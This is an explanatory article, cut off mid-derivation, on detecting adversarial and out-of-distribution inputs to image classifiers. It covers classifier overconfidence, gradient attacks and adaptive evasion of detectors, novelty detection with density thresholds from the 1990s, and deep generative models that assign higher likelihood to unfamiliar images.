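# Detecting adversarial and anomalous inputs with statistics and generative models, from 1990s novelty detection to image classifiers

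## Anomalous inputs, adversarial inputs and how a detector is judged

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Developers build one by training a neural network on labelled pictures, and the trained network returns a category for any picture of the right size, even one that belongs to no category on the list. It can also return the wrong category for a picture that somebody has altered slightly to cause that error. A detector is an additional component that tries to flag both kinds of input so that a person or another system can reject them. Research on detectors goes back to the novelty detection of the 1990s and grew quickly after 2013, when two research groups showed how easily small changes to an image can mislead a neural network.

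### From pixels to probabilities

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The values that the inner layers compute for a given image are its hidden features. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

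$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability commonly serves as its confidence.

If a network with three classes, cat, dog and horse, computes logits of 5, 2 and 1 for a picture, softmax converts them to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Logits of −5, −8 and −9 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A picture that scores badly for every class can therefore still be classified as a cat with 93.6% confidence. The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of these". The network estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$, assuming that one of the labels is right. It does not estimate $p(x)$, which is how likely such an image is to occur.

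### The image datasets

Most experiments on detectors for image classifiers use one or more of four public datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| SVHN | House numbers cropped from street photographs, colour | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
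| ImageNet | Large colour photographs | Varies; usually cropped to about 224 × 224 | About 150,000 | 1,000 |

MNIST is by far the easiest, and ordinary networks classify more than 99% of its test digits correctly. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have images of the same size but no classes in common, so researchers often train a network on one and use the other for unfamiliar images.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar pictures

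In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST. For 98.35% of them, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. Nearly half of these answers were 5s and none were 8s. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a different MNIST network had an average confidence of 91% on noise.

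Networks can also give high-confidence predictions on real photographs unlike their training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers from SVHN. Its average confidence was 80%, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10's own test images. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) used pictures of striped textures as a test case because a standard ImageNet network classifies them with high confidence.

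Hein and colleagues also proved that ReLU networks must become highly confident far from their training data. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays inside one region. There the gaps between the highest logit and the others grow linearly with the factor, and since softmax exponentiates those gaps, the confidence approaches 100%. The proof assumes only the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in that region, and it holds for almost every starting input.

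Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. The paper tested how much this matters by scaling up noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for the MNIST network. After the scaled images were clipped to the valid pixel range, the CIFAR-10 network still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%.

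Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because their outputs depend on the distance to stored reference points, so they return nearly equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that these networks generalise poorly. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates as an input moves far from the data. The guarantee applies only at great distances, and a photograph of a house number is not far from a photograph of a truck in this sense.

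### Anomalous inputs and adversarial examples

An anomalous input, or novelty, is one unlike the data a model was trained on. The term does not imply an attacker. The house numbers above are anomalous for the CIFAR-10 network. Other examples are a picture from a faulty camera and an X-ray of a disease missing from the training set. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that the literature often uses the terms "anomaly detection" and "novelty detection" together. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the now common phrase "out-of-distribution detection".

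An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In the best-known case, Goodfellow and colleagues shifted the pixel values of a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and an ImageNet network classified it as a gibbon. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

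Their explanation for why such tiny changes suffice is that the effects add up. A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of $n$ input values by a small amount $\epsilon$, always in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel is too small to see. Random noise of the same size has little effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

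Anomalous inputs and adversarial examples call for different remedies. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for a photo of a house number, so the only good outcome is to reject it. An adversarially altered photo of a panda still shows a panda, and a better classifier could label it correctly. The network also responds differently to the two kinds of input. Hein and colleagues measured an average confidence of 100.0% on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 test images, higher than on the originals, because the attack had been optimised to produce high confidence.

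An input can be both anomalous and adversarial. The same authors started from noise images and adjusted them to raise the network's confidence, which also reached 100.0%. Such an image is anomalous in its content and adversarial because an attacker has optimised it.

### Distortion and the main attacks

Distortion is the distance between an adversarial example and the original image, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three norms in common use. For an original $x$ and an altered image $x'$:

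- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |x_i - x'_i|$.

If an attacker turns one black pixel of an MNIST digit white, the distortion is 1 under the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. If the attacker instead changes all 784 pixels by 0.1, L0 is 784, L2 is 2.8 and L-infinity is 0.1. None of the norms matches human perception well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) still defends their use, arguing that a system that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

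The size of the permitted distortion differs between datasets. Tests on CIFAR-10 often allow an L-infinity change of 0.031, or 8 steps on a scale of 256. Tests on MNIST commonly allow 0.25 or 0.3, because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper and people can still read the digit after a change that large.

Three families of attack recur in the experiments. All use the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

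- The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step.
- Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack, from the 2016 paper, searches for the smallest distortion that produces a chosen wrong class.

A detector's success means little unless we know which attack it was tested against. Goodfellow and colleagues designed the fast gradient sign method for speed, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same level of error. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

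### Attackers who know about the detector

A static attack ignores any detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the detector and tries to fool both it and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), who defeated ten early detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, divide attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all of the detector's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and how the developers trained the detector, but doesn't have a copy of the trained detector.

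Assuming a well-informed attacker follows a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard a test against static attacks as necessary but of very limited use. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of proposed defences tested adaptively by their own designers rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The same study circumvented all thirteen recent defences it examined, although almost all had an adaptive test in the original paper. An adaptive test by a detector's own designers is thus better evidence than a static one, but how much better depends on how hard they tried to defeat the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that detectors can look effective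 against fixed attacks and fail once the attacker targets the detector's score. For the same reason, *GraphRectify* (2026) includes attacks on the classifier and detector together in its final evaluation.

Keeping the model secret offers limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another with a different design or different training data. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to different models learning similar weights for the same task. Transfer lets an attacker make examples using a substitute model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that examples made this way, after only 800 queries to each target, misled a commercial classifier from Amazon 96% of the time and one from Google 89% of the time.

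Transfer also helps expose gradient masking, a common source of error in testing, in which a defence looks strong only because the attacker's gradients have become useless. For example, if a system rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying, a tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the output. The gradient is then zero nearly everywhere, so an attack that follows it fails, even though images that fool the system still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which named this category of defences, showed that examples transferred from a substitute model could get past them.

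In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven depended on a form of gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. They also listed warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access, or unlimited distortion fails to raise the attack's success rate to 100%.

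### Detection rates, false alarms and base rates

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds, and the area under the curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number.

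The AUROC is the chance that a random bad input scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose two bad inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The bad input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5.

The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it can be high even when a network is very confident on anomalous inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network was 91% confident on noise, but it was usually more confident on real digits, and low confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. The ranking can also be reversed. When Hein and colleagues used low confidence to detect adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.034 because the network was nearly always more confident on the adversarial images than on the ordinary ones.

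A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly. For house numbers shown to the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 0.85, but a threshold that passed 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images also passed 78% of the house numbers. The detector therefore caught 22% of the house numbers at a false positive rate of 5%. Hein and colleagues list the 78% as a false positive rate because they treat normal images as the positive class, so anyone comparing papers has to check which convention each uses.

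The ROC curve and the AUROC do not reflect how rare bad inputs are. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

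Published tests seldom resemble this situation. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a false positive rate of 2% and then tests on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. On such a test set, 95% of the example detector's alarms would be correct. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC on a mix of clean and adversarial images. These figures are useful for comparing detectors, but an operator cannot tell from them how many alarms will be false.

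### Two hypotheses about bad inputs

Detectors rest on two hypotheses about how bad inputs differ from normal ones. One is that bad inputs are improbable under the distribution that produced the normal data. A designer who accepts this can detect them without a classifier by training a density model, which assigns each possible input a probability density, or likelihood, and flagging any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold.

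The idea seems close to true by definition for anomalous inputs, but for adversarial examples it depends on the assumption that natural images fill only a thin sheet, or manifold, within the space of possible pixel values, and that an attack moves an image off that sheet. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the explanations for why attacks work. Even if the assumption is right, the attack moves the image only a very short distance, so a density model has to be accurate enough to detect the change. An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gave some reason for doubt. They attacked a generative model of MNIST that could also classify digits, and it misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial examples. They did not test whether the model's likelihoods could be used to detect those examples, so the hypothesis remained open.

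The other hypothesis is that bad inputs produce measurable signs in the classifier, such as an unusual pattern of hidden features, an odd set of logits, or a prediction that changes when someone blurs the picture. Low confidence is the simplest candidate. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to beat for anomalous inputs. It fails against adversarial examples, as the AUROC of 0.034 shows, so detectors aimed at attackers look for subtler signs. Some designers train the detector on known adversarial examples, and others train it only on normal data. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) organise their survey, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, by this division.

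An image's likelihood and its measured effect on the classifier are both numbers computed from the image, so an attacker who can compute them can try to optimise against them. The attacker needs an image that fools the classifier, stays close to the original and receives an ordinary score from the detector. Either kind of detector is therefore reliable against such an attacker only if no such image exists or one is very hard to find.

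## A density threshold for an oil pipeline: novelty detection in the 1990s

Some offshore platforms send oil ashore in the same pipe as water and gas, because separating the three at sea is expensive. Operators still need to know how much oil is flowing, both to manage the reservoir and to measure how much oil passes to a new owner. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) applies neural networks to this problem, because they can learn from labelled measurements when a system is too difficult to model from first principles. The measurements can come from two gamma-ray beams of different energies, which pass through the pipe without disturbing the flow. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* explains that the readings are hard to interpret because oil, water and gas can be arranged in so many ways inside a pipe.

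Christopher Bishop, then at AEA Technology in Harwell, England, used pipeline monitoring to study the reliability of trained neural networks, first in *Neural network validation* (1993) and then in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Industrial users were reluctant to adopt neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors. He investigated how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and demonstrated it on pipeline monitoring.

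The concern was also commercial. Lloyd's Register, a ship classification company that certifies safety-related systems, commissioned a project on the subject from Aston University. Paven (1996) reported in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* that there was still no established method for validating systems that contained neural networks.

### Why errors grow where training data are sparse

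The link between novelty and error follows from the way developers train a network. Hodge and Austin (2004), in *A survey of outlier detection methodologies*, describe Bishop's network as having a single hidden layer and learning by minimising the squared difference between its output and the correct value. For one output $y(x)$ and a correct value $t$, the average error over a very large training set is

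$$E = \int \big(y(x) - \langle t \mid x \rangle\big)^2\, p(x)\, dx + \int \mathrm{var}(t \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

where $\langle t \mid x \rangle$ is the average correct value for inputs equal to $x$, and $p(x)$ is the density of the training inputs. The second integral is noise in the data, which no choice of weights can reduce. Training therefore works on the first integral, in which $p(x)$ multiplies every mistake. A mistake of 10 units in a region that holds 0.1% of the data adds as much to $E$ as a mistake of 0.32 units everywhere. Where $p(x)$ is close to zero, the network's output can be almost anything without affecting the training error.

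Bishop therefore tied confidence in the output to the density of the input, so that confidence is high where data are plentiful and low where the network has to extrapolate. An output can still be right at low density, since the network may extrapolate correctly by luck or because the true relationship is simple, and it can be wrong at high density. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, lists the input distribution as one of several influences on uncertainty, along with noise in the target values and uncertainty about the network's parameters.

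The same paper describes the reject option, an earlier version of Hendrycks and Gimpel's low-confidence test. The reject option is meant for inputs that fall where two classes overlap, not for inputs far from every class.

### Estimating the density

To use $p(x)$ as a measure of novelty, a developer has to estimate it from examples. Kernel density estimation, also known as the method of Parzen windows, places a small bump on each training point and averages the bumps. With $n$ training points $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions and Gaussian bumps of width $h$, the estimate is

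$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

If the training data are 1, 2 and 6 and the width is 1, the estimated density is 0.21 at 2, 0.037 at 4 and 0.00004 at 10. If the width is too small, the estimate falls almost to zero between neighbouring training points and the detector flags normal inputs, while too large a width spreads the bumps into regions where no data occur.

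A kernel estimate needs every training point each time it evaluates an input. A Gaussian mixture replaces them with a smaller number of components, each with its own centre, spread and share of the data:

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_j\, \mathcal N(x;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Jordan and Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, call this a probabilistic form of clustering. Their example of density estimation is an early application to images. Tarassenko trained a model on mammograms without cancer, and an experienced clinician looked more closely at regions where the model's estimated density was low.

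### Deriving the threshold

Bayes' theorem shows when a density threshold is the right rule. Let $p(x)$ be the density of normal inputs, $q(x)$ the density of novel ones, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are novel. Then

$$P(\text{novel} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

The difficulty is $q(x)$, because nobody has a representative sample of the unexpected. The simplest assumption is that novel inputs are spread evenly over a region of volume $V$, so that $q(x) = 1/V$ throughout it. Everything in the formula except $p(x)$ is then a constant, and the probability of novelty rises steadily as $p(x)$ falls. Flagging every input that is more likely novel than normal means flagging those with

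$$p(x) < \frac{\pi}{(1-\pi)\, V}$$

Under this assumption, no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average. If a missed novelty is worse than a false alarm, the threshold moves up, but the rule still depends only on $p(x)$.

Suppose normal inputs are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% of inputs are novel and spread evenly between −10 and 10. The probability that an input is novel is about 0.1% at $x = 0$, 10% at $x = 3$ and 79% at $x = 4$. It reaches 50% at $x = \pm 3.65$. A detector that flags inputs beyond those points flags 0.026% of normal inputs, and about 96% of its alarms are correct. It detects 63% of novel inputs and misses the other 37%, which fall between −3.65 and 3.65, where novel numbers look like normal ones.

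These results depend heavily on the assumption about $q(x)$. The table compares the even spread with two other possibilities, again with 1% of inputs novel. In one, a fault shifts readings upwards, so novel inputs have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. In the other, a sensor sticks near zero, and novel inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01.

| Input $x$ | Density of normal data | Novelty if spread evenly | Novelty if shifted upwards | Novelty if stuck near zero |
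|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.00013 | 79% | Below 0.001% | Practically 0% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 10% | 36% | Practically 0% |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 79% | 80% | Practically 0% |

With the upward shift, −4 and 4 are equally improbable as normal readings, but only 4 is suspicious. With the stuck sensor, the most probable normal reading is also the most suspicious, so a density threshold ranks the inputs in exactly the wrong order. In general, how suspicious an input is depends on the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, and the density $p(x)$ alone can replace that ratio only when $q(x)$ is flat.

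Even if we assume $q(x)$ is flat, we still have to choose its range. If the novel inputs in the example were spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000, the probability of novelty at $x = 4$ would drop from 79% to under 4%, because few of them would land near 4.

### A density model beside a classifier

Padhraic Smyth of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied this calculation to the large antennas that track spacecraft. A neural network already monitored the motors that point the antennas. It received 12 features computed from each four-second window of sensor data and gave probabilities for normal operation and three known faults: a failed tachometer, a noisy tachometer and a short circuit in an amplifier. It had no category for the thousands of other ways an antenna can go wrong.

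*Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) added an "unknown" state to a classifier, along with a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training data. Smyth assumed a flat density for unknown faults between fixed bounds on the features, and used Bayes' theorem to compute the probability of the unknown state. He then divided the remaining probability among the known states in proportion to the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives a failed tachometer 90% and the density model gives the unknown state 79%, the final probability of a failed tachometer is 90% of 21%, or 19%. A hidden Markov model also smoothed the estimates over time, based on how long each state usually lasts.

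In a test on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, Smyth's team introduced two known faults at set times. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before the first fault, the system reported an unknown state. An inspection of the raw data found large disturbances of unknown origin, though the report had at first looked like a false alarm. Without the density model, the system also detected a problem but labelled it as one of the known faults. When Smyth left known faults out of the classifier's training and presented them later, the system assigned them to the unknown state in every case. The density model alone detected unknown states about as well, but was much worse at telling the known ones apart.

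The evidence comes from one type of machine, and Smyth did not report false positive rates over long periods of operation. He acknowledged that choosing a density for data of unknown origin is "basically ill-posed", but he considered it no easier to set a density threshold directly. Choosing a flat density and a prior probability can be seen as a way to compute the threshold from assumptions that an engineer can at least discuss.

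### Growing a mixture during training

Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, tried to reduce the number of thresholds set by hand. Their Gaussian mixture grows during training on normal data. It absorbs a new example that is close enough to an existing component, and adds a component if the distance exceeds a threshold. According to Hodge and Austin, the training procedure determines this threshold automatically, and its final value becomes the novelty boundary. An input is therefore novel if it would have required a new component during training.

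They applied the method to medical signals to detect epileptic seizures within a recording. A seizure detector of this kind can learn without examples of seizures, but its training data must cover the full range of normal activity, because any normal pattern missing from the data will set off a false alarm.

### Reconstruction and prediction errors

Other researchers measured novelty without estimating a density. An auto-associative network, now usually called an autoencoder, learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a layer with too few units to copy everything. It therefore relies on regularities in the training data and distorts inputs that lack them. Hodge and Austin describe a 1995 version by Japkowicz and colleagues, who trained the network only on normal data and counted how many outputs differed from the inputs.

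In *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks* (2002), Hawkins, He and colleagues believed they were the first to detect outliers with a replicator network. Their network has three hidden layers. The middle layer has three units, each limited to about four output levels, so the network sorts all inputs into at most 64 groups before reconstructing them. The novelty score is the average squared difference between the input and its reconstruction.

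In a set of 567,497 web connection records, the 1% with the highest scores included all 2,211 intrusions. The detection rate was therefore 100% at a false positive rate of about 0.6%, but three in five alarms were false. In a set of breast tumour records, the 40 highest scores included 30 of the 39 malignant cases. Hawkins and colleagues, unlike Japkowicz, trained on unlabelled data that contained some of the outliers. This works only if outliers are too rare for the network to learn to reproduce them well, and the researchers had removed some outliers from both datasets to make them rare.

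An input can have low reconstruction error even where the density of normal data is very low. Suppose normal inputs are pairs of nearly equal numbers between −1 and 1, and a linear network learns to compress each pair to a single number and reconstruct it. The network will reproduce the pair (50, 50) almost perfectly, although it saw nothing like it in training. Researchers tried using autoencoders against adversarial images only much later.

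A related score is prediction error. In *Novelty detection for the identification of abnormalities* (2000), researchers at Oxford trained a network on data from a healthy turbine to predict one exhaust temperature reading from other temperatures and the engine speed. A large prediction error indicated a fault, which the paper demonstrates on an early-stage fault in a turbine at a remote site.

### Learning only the boundary

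A detector with a fixed threshold needs to know whether the density is above or below it, and the exact value elsewhere is of no use. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support vector method for novelty detection*, introduced a method that learns such a boundary directly, now known as the one-class support vector machine. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, describes the result as a close frontier around the training data. The user chooses a kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, and a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1. The detector flags an input $x$ if

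$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) < \rho$$

Training sets the cut-off $\rho$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, which must add up to 1 and each be at most $1/(\nu n)$. At most a share $\nu$ of the training points can fall outside the boundary, so if $\nu$ is 0.05, up to 5% of them will count as novel.

With a Gaussian kernel, this formula closely resembles the Parzen estimate. If $\nu$ is 1, every weight must equal $1/n$, and the left-hand side becomes the Parzen density up to a constant factor. For smaller values of $\nu$, most weights can be zero, and only the remaining points, the support vectors, affect the boundary. Hodge and Austin say these are often less than 10% of the training set. The method saves computation and avoids estimating a full density, but it still treats distance from the normal data as the sign of novelty, so it would also fail on the stuck sensor. Research on the method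 continues, and *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* appeared in December 2025.

### Favourable conditions

These detectors suited industrial and medical monitoring because normal data were plentiful and examples of failure were scarce. Hodge and Austin point out that sabotaging an aircraft engine just to record the result would be extremely costly. A classifier trained on past faults may also miss a new kind of fault, whereas a model of normal operation can flag anything sufficiently unusual.

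These detectors also faced no opponent who adapted to them. A failing tachometer does not adjust its readings to look normal. The web intrusions were attacks, but they were recorded before the replicator network existed, so they amount to a static attack. The derivation of the threshold assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly over the possible range, but an adaptive attacker would not spread them that way. In the numerical example, 37% of novel inputs escape detection by chance because they fall within the normal range. An attacker who knows the threshold can choose every input from that range, if some inputs there also cause the error the attacker wants.

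The inputs also had few dimensions. Smyth used only 2 of his 12 features for the density model because density models scale poorly with the number of inputs when the amount of training data is fixed. He chose the two he judged most sensitive to changes in the system. Hawkins and colleagues used four features of each network connection and nine of each tumour.

A kernel estimate relies on training points near the input, and in many dimensions there are hardly any. If data are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube that contains 1% of them has sides 10% as long in two dimensions. In 12 dimensions the sides are 68% as long, and in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image they are 99.4% as long. The "neighbourhood" of a point covers almost the whole range of every pixel, so an average over it reveals very little about the point. Small errors also multiply across dimensions. If a model treats the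 dimensions as independent and overestimates the density by 1% in each, the overall estimate is about 2% too high in two dimensions and about 2,400 times too high in 784.

Jordan and Bishop saw a solution in the strong correlations usually found between real measurements, which confine the data to a region with far fewer effective dimensions than inputs. A model can place its components along that region without using any on empty space. Images have this property too, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but a few Gaussian components cannot capture the structure of photographs. Researchers later built neural networks to model the density of whole images, and some of these gave unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood than the kind they were trained on.

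## Image models that give unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood

By the late 2010s, neural networks could model whole images well enough to generate realistic new ones, which made it practical to apply Bishop's density threshold to photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether such models give unfamiliar pictures a low likelihood. Models trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore accept most of the house numbers and mainly flag animals and vehicles.

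### How an image model assigns a likelihood

The experiments covered PixelCNNs, flows and variational autoencoders. A PixelCNN treats an image as a sequence of $d$ values and predicts each value from the ones before it. (The PixelDefend defence against adversarial images also relies on a PixelCNN.) The log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the log-probabilities of its values:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

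A flow converts an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers $z = f(x)$ through a series of invertible steps. Its developers choose a simple distribution for $z$, usually a standard Gaussian, and train the steps to make the training images as likely as possible. The log-likelihood has two terms:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Suppose $f$ doubles a single number. An input of 0.5 becomes 1, where the standard normal density is 0.24, and the density of the input is twice that, or 0.48. Without the factor of two, the total probability of all inputs would be one half. Two widely used flows, RealNVP and Glow, consist largely of coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves some of the values unchanged and uses them to compute how to scale and shift the others,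 which makes the step easy to invert and its volume term easy to compute.

A variational autoencoder has one network that turns an image into a random code $z$ and another that reconstructs the image from the code. The likelihood of an image is an average over all possible codes, which is too expensive to compute exactly, so developers use a lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb E_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

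The bound is high if the model can accurately reconstruct the image from codes drawn from $q(z \mid x)$ and if this distribution is close to $p(z)$, the distribution of codes that the model assumes.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Researchers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The table shows the figures Nalisnick and colleagues measured with Glow. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, in the same format as MNIST.

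| Training data | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey image | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 15.773 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain black image | 0.339 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 8.686 |

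The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 1.1 bits per dimension, or roughly 3,300 bits for an image of 3,072 values. A typical house-number image therefore had a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so outliers did not cause the difference.

The same thing happened with other datasets. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the faces. Glow trained on ImageNet gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet, and gave CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 a modestly higher one. RealNVP behaved like Glow. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders also failed on both of the main pairs, CIFAR-10 with SVHN and Fashion-MNIST with MNIST.

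Swapping the training and test datasets removed the problem. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigned CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigned Fashion-MNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. A developer who tested only in this direction would have concluded that the detector worked.

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have closed it either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout.

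### Why low variance raises the likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN images still had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The volume term had seemed responsible because of the results from the original Glow. There, the converted SVHN images had a slightly lower density than the converted CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but their volume term was higher and outweighed the difference.

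This constant-volume version is simple enough to analyse approximately. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ that of the unfamiliar images, and suppose both have the same mean. Expanding the model's log-likelihood to second order around that mean, and ignoring correlations between pixels, gives

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb E_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_i h_i \left(\sigma_{q,i}^2 - \sigma_{p^*,i}^2\right)$$

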